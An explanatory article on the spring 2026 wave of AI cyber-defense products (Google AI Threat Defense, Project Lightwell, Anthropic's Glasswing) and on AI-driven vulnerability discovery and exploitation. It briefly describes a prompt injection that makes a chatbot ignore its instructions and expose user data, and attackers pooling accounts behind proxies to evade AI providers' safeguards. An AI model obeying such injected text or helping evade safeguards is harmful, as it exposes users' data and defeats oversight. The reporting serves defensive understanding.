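# Google AI Threat Defense, IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell, and the spring 2026 rush of AI cyber-defense launches

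## Why companies rushed out AI security products in spring 2026

Google AI Threat Defense and Project Lightwell are commercial programs for repairing security flaws in software. On May 27, 2026, Google launched AI Threat Defense, a platform that finds, ranks and fixes flaws in a customer's systems. A day later, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment to supply companies with repaired versions of the open source software they already run. Open source software is code whose authors publish it for anyone to use and change. Banks, telephone companies and utilities depend on it, and they often use the same pieces.

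Several other companies and industry groups launched similar programs between April and July 2026 and gave much the same reason. They said frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, had begun to find flaws faster than people could repair them, and that attackers could use such models too. The evidence is good for the first claim but weaker for the second, and one figure often cited to support the second describes the year before these models arrived.

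### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading other customers' records. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw. Repairing a flaw starts with finding it, and the finder may be a researcher, an automated tool, one of the software's developers, or an attacker who keeps quiet about it.

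The next step is triage, which means checking whether the reported flaw is real and how serious it is, then deciding what to fix first. This depends partly on reachability, or whether an attacker can get to the flawed code in the deployed system. Fixing a dangerous function can usually wait if no outside input reaches it.

Anyone who finds a flaw in open source code has to tell its maintainers, who are often volunteers. A typical business application relies on many open source components written by others, called dependencies. The original project behind each one is called "upstream". Finders normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainers privately and publish only after a fix or an agreed deadline. This period of secrecy is called the embargo. Google's research team Project Zero, for instance, allows 90 days. Under a trial policy described in SecurityWeek's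 *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy*, the team also announces within a week that it has reported a flaw, which product the flaw is in, and when the deadline expires. The policy is meant to shorten the delay between an upstream fix and its arrival in the products that contain the code.

The maintainers then write a patch, test it and publish it in a new release. Around this time the flaw usually receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Users can check whether their programs contain the affected component, which is easiest if they keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of each program's components.

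A security fix protects no one until it is installed, and installation is particularly difficult for large companies. Many of them run pinned versions, meaning that an application keeps using one fixed release of a dependency so that updates cannot break it. This is sensible, because a newer release may change how a function behaves, drop a feature or pull in further dependencies, and any of these can stop a payment system that worked the day before. So a bank tests its application against one release and keeps using it, sometimes for years, while the maintainers tend to repair only recent versions. When a serious flaw turns up, the bank can upgrade across years of changes at once, or it can find someone to make a backport, a fix written for a newer version and reworked to fit the older one. Backporting takes skill because the code around the flaw has often changed between the two versions.

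Some dependencies have no newer version to copy a fix from. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), estimated in an interview with Infosecurity Magazine that between 16% and 40% of open source projects have been abandoned or retired while people still use them. A company without a fix can fall back on a virtual patch, a rule in a firewall or similar device that blocks attacks on the flaw without changing the program.

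Remediation, which means finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix, is slow even when the danger is public. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reported a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

AI first affected this process at the triage step, mostly by producing worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had run a bug bounty since April 2019, paying outsiders who reported genuine flaws. They ended it on January 31, 2026, after a flood of low-quality AI-written reports. In the announcement, curl (2026) called the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project moved its security reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, but decided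 within weeks that this had been a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, as curl (2026) explained in a second post, but did not resume paying for reports.

Even a worthless report takes time to review. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), published in March, Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now got hundreds at once. Each could take a maintainer two to eight unpaid hours. Later that month, on March 17, the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from the companies whose models were producing many of the findings: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and its sister initiative Alpha-Omega manage the fund, which is meant to give maintainers tools and help for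 sorting AI-generated reports and fixing the flaws they describe. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem.

During the spring the complaint changed. Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers had begun receiving an influx of genuine findings. He dated the shift to Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which OpenAI followed with its own cyber programs. Daniel Stenberg, the curl founder who had shut the bounty down, came to see AI tools as valuable for finding vulnerabilities. HackerOne gave a related reason when the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that rewards people who find flaws in open source projects, paused its payouts. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne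 said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". As a result, Node.js, a platform for running web applications, lost its reward money, though its team still accepts reports.

Valid reports create a separate problem because many people find the same flaw. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and sending in the same vulnerabilities. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' open letter of June 25, acknowledges that the companies that signed it contribute to the problem, since dozens of firms scanning one library and each filing a report can overwhelm its maintainers. It adds that every extra party that holds an unpatched flaw raises the odds of a leak during the embargo. Several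 of the new programs therefore took the form of a clearinghouse, a body that collects reports from many parties, removes duplicates and arranges the fixes.

The team behind OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. At Robinson's rate of two to eight hours each, the workload would have risen from between 18 and 72 hours a month to between 140 and 560, or the equivalent of one to three and a half full-time jobs. This is a rough estimate, since enquiries are quicker to answer than reports, but it suggests why a small team can't handle the increase just by working harder.

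Invalid AI-generated bug reports remained a problem. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers the open source code Google itself publishes, including the programming language Go. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) put the rewards at between $100 and $31,337. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". In March it had warned of a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). The suspension is narrower than some headlines implied, because Google still takes reports about its software supply chain and earlier submissions stand. Google has set no date for reopening, and *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze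 its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quoted only a commitment to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments for the same reason and now accepts only reports that a person has verified by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise's *Due to AI*. Money probably explains part of the difference between these programs and the kernel's mailing list. If a report takes almost no effort to generate and one in a hundred earns money, someone will send all hundred. Better models have given maintainers more true findings, but people still have a reason to submit false ones, and maintainers have to sort through both. Companies that scan their own code have a similar problem. In the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of practitioners, false positives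 from scanning tools raised workloads by 30%, and three in five teams shipped code faster than security reviews could keep up.

### What attackers have done with AI

On May 11, about two weeks before AI Threat Defense launched, Google's threat researchers reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. This one let an intruder bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open source system administration tool. Signs that AI had written the code included textbook Python formatting and a made-up severity score (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals planned to attack many targets, but their own errors probably interfered, and Google alerted the vendor in time for a patch. The same research described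 state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for vulnerabilities (The Next Web, *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*).

By September, Google's investigators were reporting in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that attackers had gone from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents carry out parts of an operation, such as surveying a target, confirming that a vulnerability works and collecting passwords. Some attackers pool paid accounts behind proxy servers to get around the AI companies' safeguards and avoid their bills.

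It is hard to tell how common this is. The security company Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026). That is probably an undercount, because an attacker can use a model to write an exploit without leaving any trace of the model on the victim's machines. Still, 8% is far below what we would expect if AI drove most break-ins.

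The best broad data come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) gave the main numbers in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. New CVEs doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The group saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 was seen in attacks. The rise in disclosures may also have causes other than AI. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news story on the same study, noted that many came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink.

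Google's researchers attributed most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after a patch is out. Attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to see which lines changed, work back to the flaw, and attack those who have not yet installed the fix. AI models are well suited to such comparisons. The researchers wrote only that "it is possible" that attackers use AI to speed this up, while the signatories of the Akrites letter stated it as a fact. N-days account for only a slim majority of the growth, roughly four of the seven additional exploited flaws a month. The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6 for all exploited flaws, and from eight to 11 for zero-days.

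In one case from the study, a defensive AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The discovery started a race between defenders trying to fix the flaw and attackers trying to exploit it. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined by the seventh day. It is unknown whether any of the attackers used AI.

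### The week before the patch

The claim that attacks now arrive, on average, a week before the patch comes from *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly report on its investigations (Kutscher, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

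The measurement counts the days from a patch's release to the first known attack, for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A zero-day gets a negative number because the attack comes before the patch. The result depends heavily on how many zero-days are in the sample and how long attackers used them in secret. In Mandiant's analysis of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. If attackers first exploited seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three flaws 14 days after it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though none of the ten was first attacked close to a week before its patch.

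The average leaves out flaws that nobody attacks, which outnumber the attacked ones by hundreds to one. It is a stronger argument for finding flaws before attackers do than for installing patches faster, since no one can install a patch that does not exist. It also provides little evidence about frontier models, because it describes 2025, and most of the fall since 2018 had happened by 2024. Kutscher wrote in the same report that Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

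Studies that start from the day a flaw becomes public are more useful for judging how fast to install patches. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) followed 332 exploited CVEs from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers struck 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the first week. Rapid7 similarly found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike looked only at exploited flaws with published exploit code and found attacks on 91% of them within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). All three companies sell protection against such attacks and counted only flaws that attackers did exploit.

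Even after a generous allowance for that, a week is much shorter than Moody's median of 87 days. This gap is the strongest justification for the products that followed, and it would exist even if attackers had never used an AI model. Finding more vulnerabilities makes the problem worse, because attackers can study each published fix while defenders are still installing it.

### Launches from April to July 2026

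- April: Project Glasswing (Anthropic)
- Spring, after Glasswing: Daybreak (OpenAI)
- May 27: AI Threat Defense (Google)
- May 28: Project Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat)
- Mid-June: Athena (Chainguard)
- June: Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (Fintech Open Source Foundation)
- June 25: Akrites (Linux Foundation)
- July: Gold Eagle (US government)
- July: Open Secure AI Alliance (NVIDIA)

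## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the backlog of unfixed flaws

Project Glasswing came first, seven weeks before Google's platform. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but did not release it to the public. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open source organizations access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic also used the model to search open source code, and it publishes running totals of the flaws it has found, reported and seen fixed. By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

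### What Mythos Preview could do

One of the first flaws Anthropic published was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained how it works in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. A computer receiving data can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps between them. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start, so an attacker could send a start value about two billion positions away from the real data. This made the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare positions overflow, and the system treated the value as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. It then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. A human reviewer would probably have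 dismissed this possibility, since no ordinary number can meet both conditions. The thousand runs that produced this finding and several dozen others cost Anthropic less than $20,000.

The model's skill at writing exploits worried Anthropic more. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already patched those flaws, so the test resembles what attackers do with n-days. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as a primary reason for restricting access to the model.

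### Who received it

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for defense, on their own code and on open source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes). Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation to help maintainers deal with the results.

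Anthropic widened the program in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October it moved the members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger scheme for security professionals, which also covers newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

### From candidate to report

To search open source code for flaws, Anthropic puts a copy of the program on a machine cut off from the internet. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the most promising. Each agent reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with steps to reproduce the problem. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

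The output is a "candidate", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, before triage. Six outside security firms reproduce candidates, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for all the findings at once, and Anthropic sends those without the outside check.

Alongside its dashboard of totals, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that it can later prove what it knew and when. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

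### Where "nearly 3,900" comes from

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported 23,019 candidate flaws from scans of more than 1,000 open source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

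Anthropic applied the second percentage to all 6,202 candidates and projected 6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870, or "nearly 3,900", high or critical flaws in open source code. IBM quoted that number six days later when it announced Project Lightwell. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws, and the other 2,780 or so rest on the assumption that the 4,450 candidates they had not examined would pass at the same rate.

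That assumption may be too generous, because Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to reviewers first. If these were also the clearest cases, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. There is no sign of a steep decline so far. Across all severities, the share of reviewed candidates that proved real rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, but that share doesn't measure how serious the bugs were.

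According to the same update, Anthropic and its partners had together found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in important software. Outsiders can't check most of that total, because the partners were largely searching their own products.

### Why so few have fixes

Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), preserved the first totals. Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on November 2, has the later totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the same numbers of reports and patches on November 30.

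| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Part of the improvement comes from a change in counting. Before the November update, Anthropic found that many of its bug reports duplicated others, and it stopped counting the duplicates. If the total still included all 1,654 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates, the November rate would be about 9%.

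Some of the shortfall is due to timing. In May, almost every report was still within the 90 days that Anthropic allowed for a fix. Many reports were also within that period in November, because the ledger had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in about two months.

Maintainers' lack of time matters at least as much. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Anthropic said high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched bugs, which in May were 75 of the 530 it had reported. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The queue has since grown. Between May and November, the model flagged almost 15,000 more candidate flaws, while Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 3,500.

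Anthropic also thinks it is undercounting fixes, because maintainers can correct a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search the code for the change. Other reports will never lead to a fix. Those sent without review may be wrong, and maintainers sometimes decline to repair a real bug because it is outside what the project promises to protect or is in code that attackers can't normally reach. The share of real, worthwhile reports that have led to a patch must therefore be higher than 12%, but nobody has published enough data to say how much higher.

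Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for business customers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic says this is because these customers own the code, whereas an open source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that flaws which partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products never reach the dashboard. The dashboard therefore leaves out what may be the more successful half of the program, and the evidence for that half is mostly the partners' own claims.

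### VulnCheck's examination of the ledger

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has compared Anthropic's claims with its ledger several times. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 entries marked fixed, 245 withdrawn and two marked as duplicates. Because more findings had been withdrawn than fixed, Garrity doubted the 91.4% "true positive rate" that Anthropic claimed at the time.

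The counts are right, but they don't show that the rate is wrong. The rate covers only the candidates that the outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, including an edit that gives a finding a new hash. The better objection is that Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even when someone else had already reported it or the maintainers will never fix it. Most findings can also fail the maintainers' own check. The maintainers of curl received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and, after hours of work, accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

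Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic says this is because Claude rates a flaw before the maintainers give their input, and they apply rules specific to their project. That is reasonable, but maintainers know best how people use their code, and Anthropic's policy is generally to accept their rating. If the maintainers' ratings in this sample held for everything Claude had flagged by May, the projection of nearly 3,900 would fall to roughly 3,150.

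Anthropic has published a more flattering comparison, in which the outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude to 88% of 1,868 findings. But these findings come from the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws when deciding what to report, so the sample probably leaves out flaws that the firms downgraded. In the May review, which included such flaws, only 69% of the real flaws kept a high or critical rating.

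There are no figures for how many findings were in unreachable code. Garrity listed reachability among the questions that maintainers have to answer for each report, but did not count the findings that were unreachable. He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that long delays waste some of the work.

VulnCheck's follow-up of November 9, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), was harsher and less careful. It counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, but that is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's dashboard total of flaws patched upstream rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic holds back details for some weeks after a patch. VulnCheck also took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws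 first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings. The duplicates are still bad for maintainers, who had to read some of the same bugs twice.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. But that rate, one in 221, is higher than the one in 431 that Google's researchers found for all vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The difference means little with only two cases, and flaws that defenders find first are probably exploited less often anyway.

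When *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's conclusions on November 11, Anthropic had not answered a request for comment. Anthropic does address some of the conclusions indirectly on its dashboard, where it explains the duplicates, calls its true positive count "only one proxy for impact", and describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

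### Unreviewed reports and shorter deadlines

By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the rest. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without human review. Projects have to ask for it, and the *OSS Scanner* page recommends it only to those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

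The service gets findings to maintainers sooner but leaves the triage to them. curl signed up and received 45 reports in early November. Of the 34 that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had published when VulnCheck looked, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity, and nine were still undecided. That is far worse than the 94.2% for reviewed findings, although curl is a single project and people have searched its code unusually thoroughly. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because it receives so many from all sources.

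Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, flaws it reports from January 1, 2027 will have a disclosure deadline of 30 days if they are high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, down from 90. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and the target for flaws already under attack is seven days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so a long embargo protects users less than it used to. The policy says Anthropic will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. If that fails, serious flaws may be published after 30 days even if the team needs more than 90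 to patch them, leaving users without a fix to install.

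## Google AI Threat Defense: how the platform finds and ranks flaws

On May 27, five days after Anthropic's update on Glasswing, Google launched AI Threat Defense, a platform for sorting long lists of candidate flaws. It tries to work out which flaws an attacker could use against a particular company, so that the company's engineers can fix those first. In *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, Francis deSouza (2026), chief operating officer of Google Cloud, presented it as an alternative to analyzing and patching flaws by hand.

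### What was new

Google already owned the platform's main parts. Its Gemini models supply the reasoning. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google bought for $32 billion in March 2026, maps a customer's systems and ranks the risks in them. CodeMender, an AI agent that Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, finds flaws in source code and writes patches. Mandiant's consultants help customers plan large patch rollouts and decide which old products to retire.

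The new element was the promise to connect these parts. In *Can Google's AI Threat Defense Set the Pace for Enterprise Cyber Defense?*, Futurum analysts Montenegro and Ashley (2026) thought the launch mattered more for what Google had chosen to connect than for any single tool, and added that the actual integrations would be key. The method was partly reused from Wiz's *A Framework for AI Threat Readiness*, which had already set out four similar stages. Some of its sentences reappear in Google's announcement.

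Google named Accenture, Deloitte, Netenrich, PwC and TENEX.AI as partners that would install and manage the platform for customers. Executives from Morgan Stanley, MSCI, TELUS and Thales were advising Google through a group of corporate security chiefs.

### The four steps

Google Cloud's customer guide, *Vulnerability management with AI*, describes which tool does what in each step. Several of the tools deal with APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

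| Step | Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Wiz's exposure scanner and Red Agent | Cloud settings, disk contents, running programs, API descriptions | A map of exposed systems and their owners, with tested attack paths |
| Scan and prioritize | Wiz Code (routine scans), CodeMender (deep scans), Wiz Security Graph (ranking) | Source code and the map from the first step | A ranked list of flaws |
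| Remediate | Wiz's Green Agent and CodeMender | A ranked flaw, the code behind it and its owner | A tested patch for a developer to approve |
| Monitor | Wiz Defend, Wiz's Blue Agent, Google Security Operations | Logs and live activity | A verdict on each alert, and a response to real attacks |

In the remediation step, the Green Agent traces a flaw to the code or setting that caused it and to the team responsible, then sends a plan to CodeMender. CodeMender writes and tests the patch, and a developer decides whether to install it. Google sees a particularly large opportunity in this step. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Google product director Clemens Viernickel said finding a flaw now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch can take 20 to 70 days.

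Wiz Defend monitors running systems in case attackers exploit flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the Blue Agent investigates suspicious activity to judge whether it is an attack. Google Security Operations combines the results with data from office networks, employee accounts and other clouds. If the verdict is clear, the software can isolate a machine or withdraw an account's access. Customers choose whether it does this automatically or only after a person approves.

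### How Wiz maps a company's systems

A traditional exposure scanner looks at a company from the internet, as an attacker would. It can miss a test server that nobody remembers, and it can't see what lies behind the servers it finds. Wiz combines this outside view with an inside one, according to its *Defending at Machine-Speed*. Wiz reads the settings of the customer's cloud accounts and examines the disks of the machines there without installing anything on them. Customers can also install a sensor that records which programs are running.

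Wiz then looks for APIs that the company may not know it has. The code that a website sends to a visitor's browser often contains the addresses of the APIs behind the page. Wiz's web crawler reads this code and collects the addresses, including those of forgotten test services and undocumented APIs.

All this goes into the Security Graph, a database of systems and the connections between them. It might record that a public web application runs on a machine, which uses an account that can read a customer database. Other Wiz tools trace running programs back to their source code and group systems into business services, such as billing, each with a named owner. Scans can then focus on code that is in use, and each finding can be sent to the owner of the affected service.

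### How the Red Agent tests an attack path

The map shows where an attacker could get in, but a public server may still be secure. The Red Agent, Wiz's automated attacker, tests this by trying to break in. It uses an API's description to identify what each function should do, generates possible ways to abuse it, sends requests, and changes its approach based on the replies.

Wiz (2026) gave an example from a community website that only logged-in members could enter. The agent began with the public login page, whose code contained the addresses of internal APIs. When it sent requests to them without a password, it got an error message about a missing "Tenant ID", which identifies the customer whose community a request is for. The agent found the ID in the text of the login page, and the page's code showed which field of a request should carry it. It sent a request with the ID in that field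 and received the full member list. It then got posts, comments and attachments the same way. The whole scan took five minutes.

A scanner that looks for known patterns would probably have missed this, because a login page has to be public and the ID was never supposed to work as a password. The flaw was in how the server handled the two together. Developers make mistakes like this in their own applications, so there is no CVE for a scanner to look up.

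The Red Agent is more useful for raising a flaw's priority than for lowering it. A successful break-in is strong evidence that the flaw is real and that outsiders can reach it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, since a more persistent attacker or a better model might succeed.

### From a list of findings to an order of work

Suppose a scan finds two flaws. One, rated critical, is in a reporting tool that accepts files only from another internal program. The other, rated medium, is in a public web server whose account can read the customer database. Sorting by severity would put the reporting tool first, but Wiz's criteria put the web server first because an outsider can reach it and its account has access to valuable data.

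Wiz also considers whether attackers already exploit the flaw elsewhere, whether the affected program is running and how important that program is to the business. Wiz doesn't say how much weight each factor gets, so a customer can't predict how the software would rank a particular flaw.

The factors matter most in combination. In an example from Google Cloud, a developer builds a prototype chatbot, makes it public to simplify testing, connects it to a store of real user data, and forgets about it. The Red Agent finds the new web address and reaches the user data through a prompt injection, a message that tricks the chatbot into ignoring its instructions. The Security Graph then marks the problem as critical, and the company can shut the prototype down within minutes. The public test server, the weak chatbot and the storage folder might not have seemed urgent if they had been listed as separate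 findings.

Wiz found that 19% of organizations had exposed software on systems whose permissions gave access to sensitive internal resources, while only 2% had it on a machine that also stored sensitive data. In 6%, the exposed machine had a path to administrator rights. A tool that checked only what was stored on the exposed machine would miss most of the organizations at risk. Wiz sells this analysis, and its figures count exposed software whether or not it has a known flaw.

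The ranking can also be wrong. A machine missing from the map gets no useful rank, and a firewall change can expose a previously unreachable program. Wiz tries to deal with this by scanning continuously. Google Cloud advises customers to have senior engineers review a small random sample of findings, then adjust the AI agents until their decisions match the engineers'. It also recommends skipping the proof of exploitability when a low-risk fix would take less time.

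### Why Google uses several models

deSouza wrote that no single model finds everything the others find. One may be better at spotting errors in an application's logic and another at cloud settings.

Scanning with a second model finds more flaws but also makes triage harder, which is one reason for Google to sell scanning and triage together. Suppose a program has 100 real flaws. Model A finds 60 and model B finds 50, but 30 of these are the same, so together they find 80 and model B adds only 20. If each model also raises 20 false alarms and none overlap, false alarms rise from 25% of the list with model A alone to 33% of the combined list.

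Deep scans are also slow and expensive. Suppose a company has 1,000 applications, and a deep scan costs $500 and a light one $5 (these prices are invented). Deep-scanning everything would cost $500,000. A light scan of all 1,000 plus a deep scan of the 50 riskiest would cost $5,000 + $25,000 = $30,000, so the company could do this sixteen times for the price of the full scan. But this approach depends on choosing the right 50. If 40% of the serious flaws are in the other 950 applications and only a deep scan can find them, all sixteen rounds will miss them.

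Google's guide recommends deep scans for code that outsiders can obtain, that runs with high privileges, and that handles very sensitive data. It gives extra priority to code in languages such as C, in which a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. A company that publishes only the compiled program should assume attackers can use AI to work out what the code does.

Wiz reported that during its preview the Red Agent processed more than 100 billion tokens and found more than 3,000 high or critical flaws each week, which suggests that the computing needed was roughly 33 million tokens per flaw. In November Google let CodeMender customers limit a scan to one folder or to files changed since the last scan. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as a way to control speed and cost.

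The best evidence for mixing models comes from a Wiz research system that assigns each task to the model best suited to it. According to Wiz's *Atlas*, the system scored 90.9% on CyberGym, a public benchmark for AI vulnerability research, and found more than 200 previously unknown flaws in open source code. The score doesn't measure the effect of using several models alone, because Wiz also built the tools and instructions around them.

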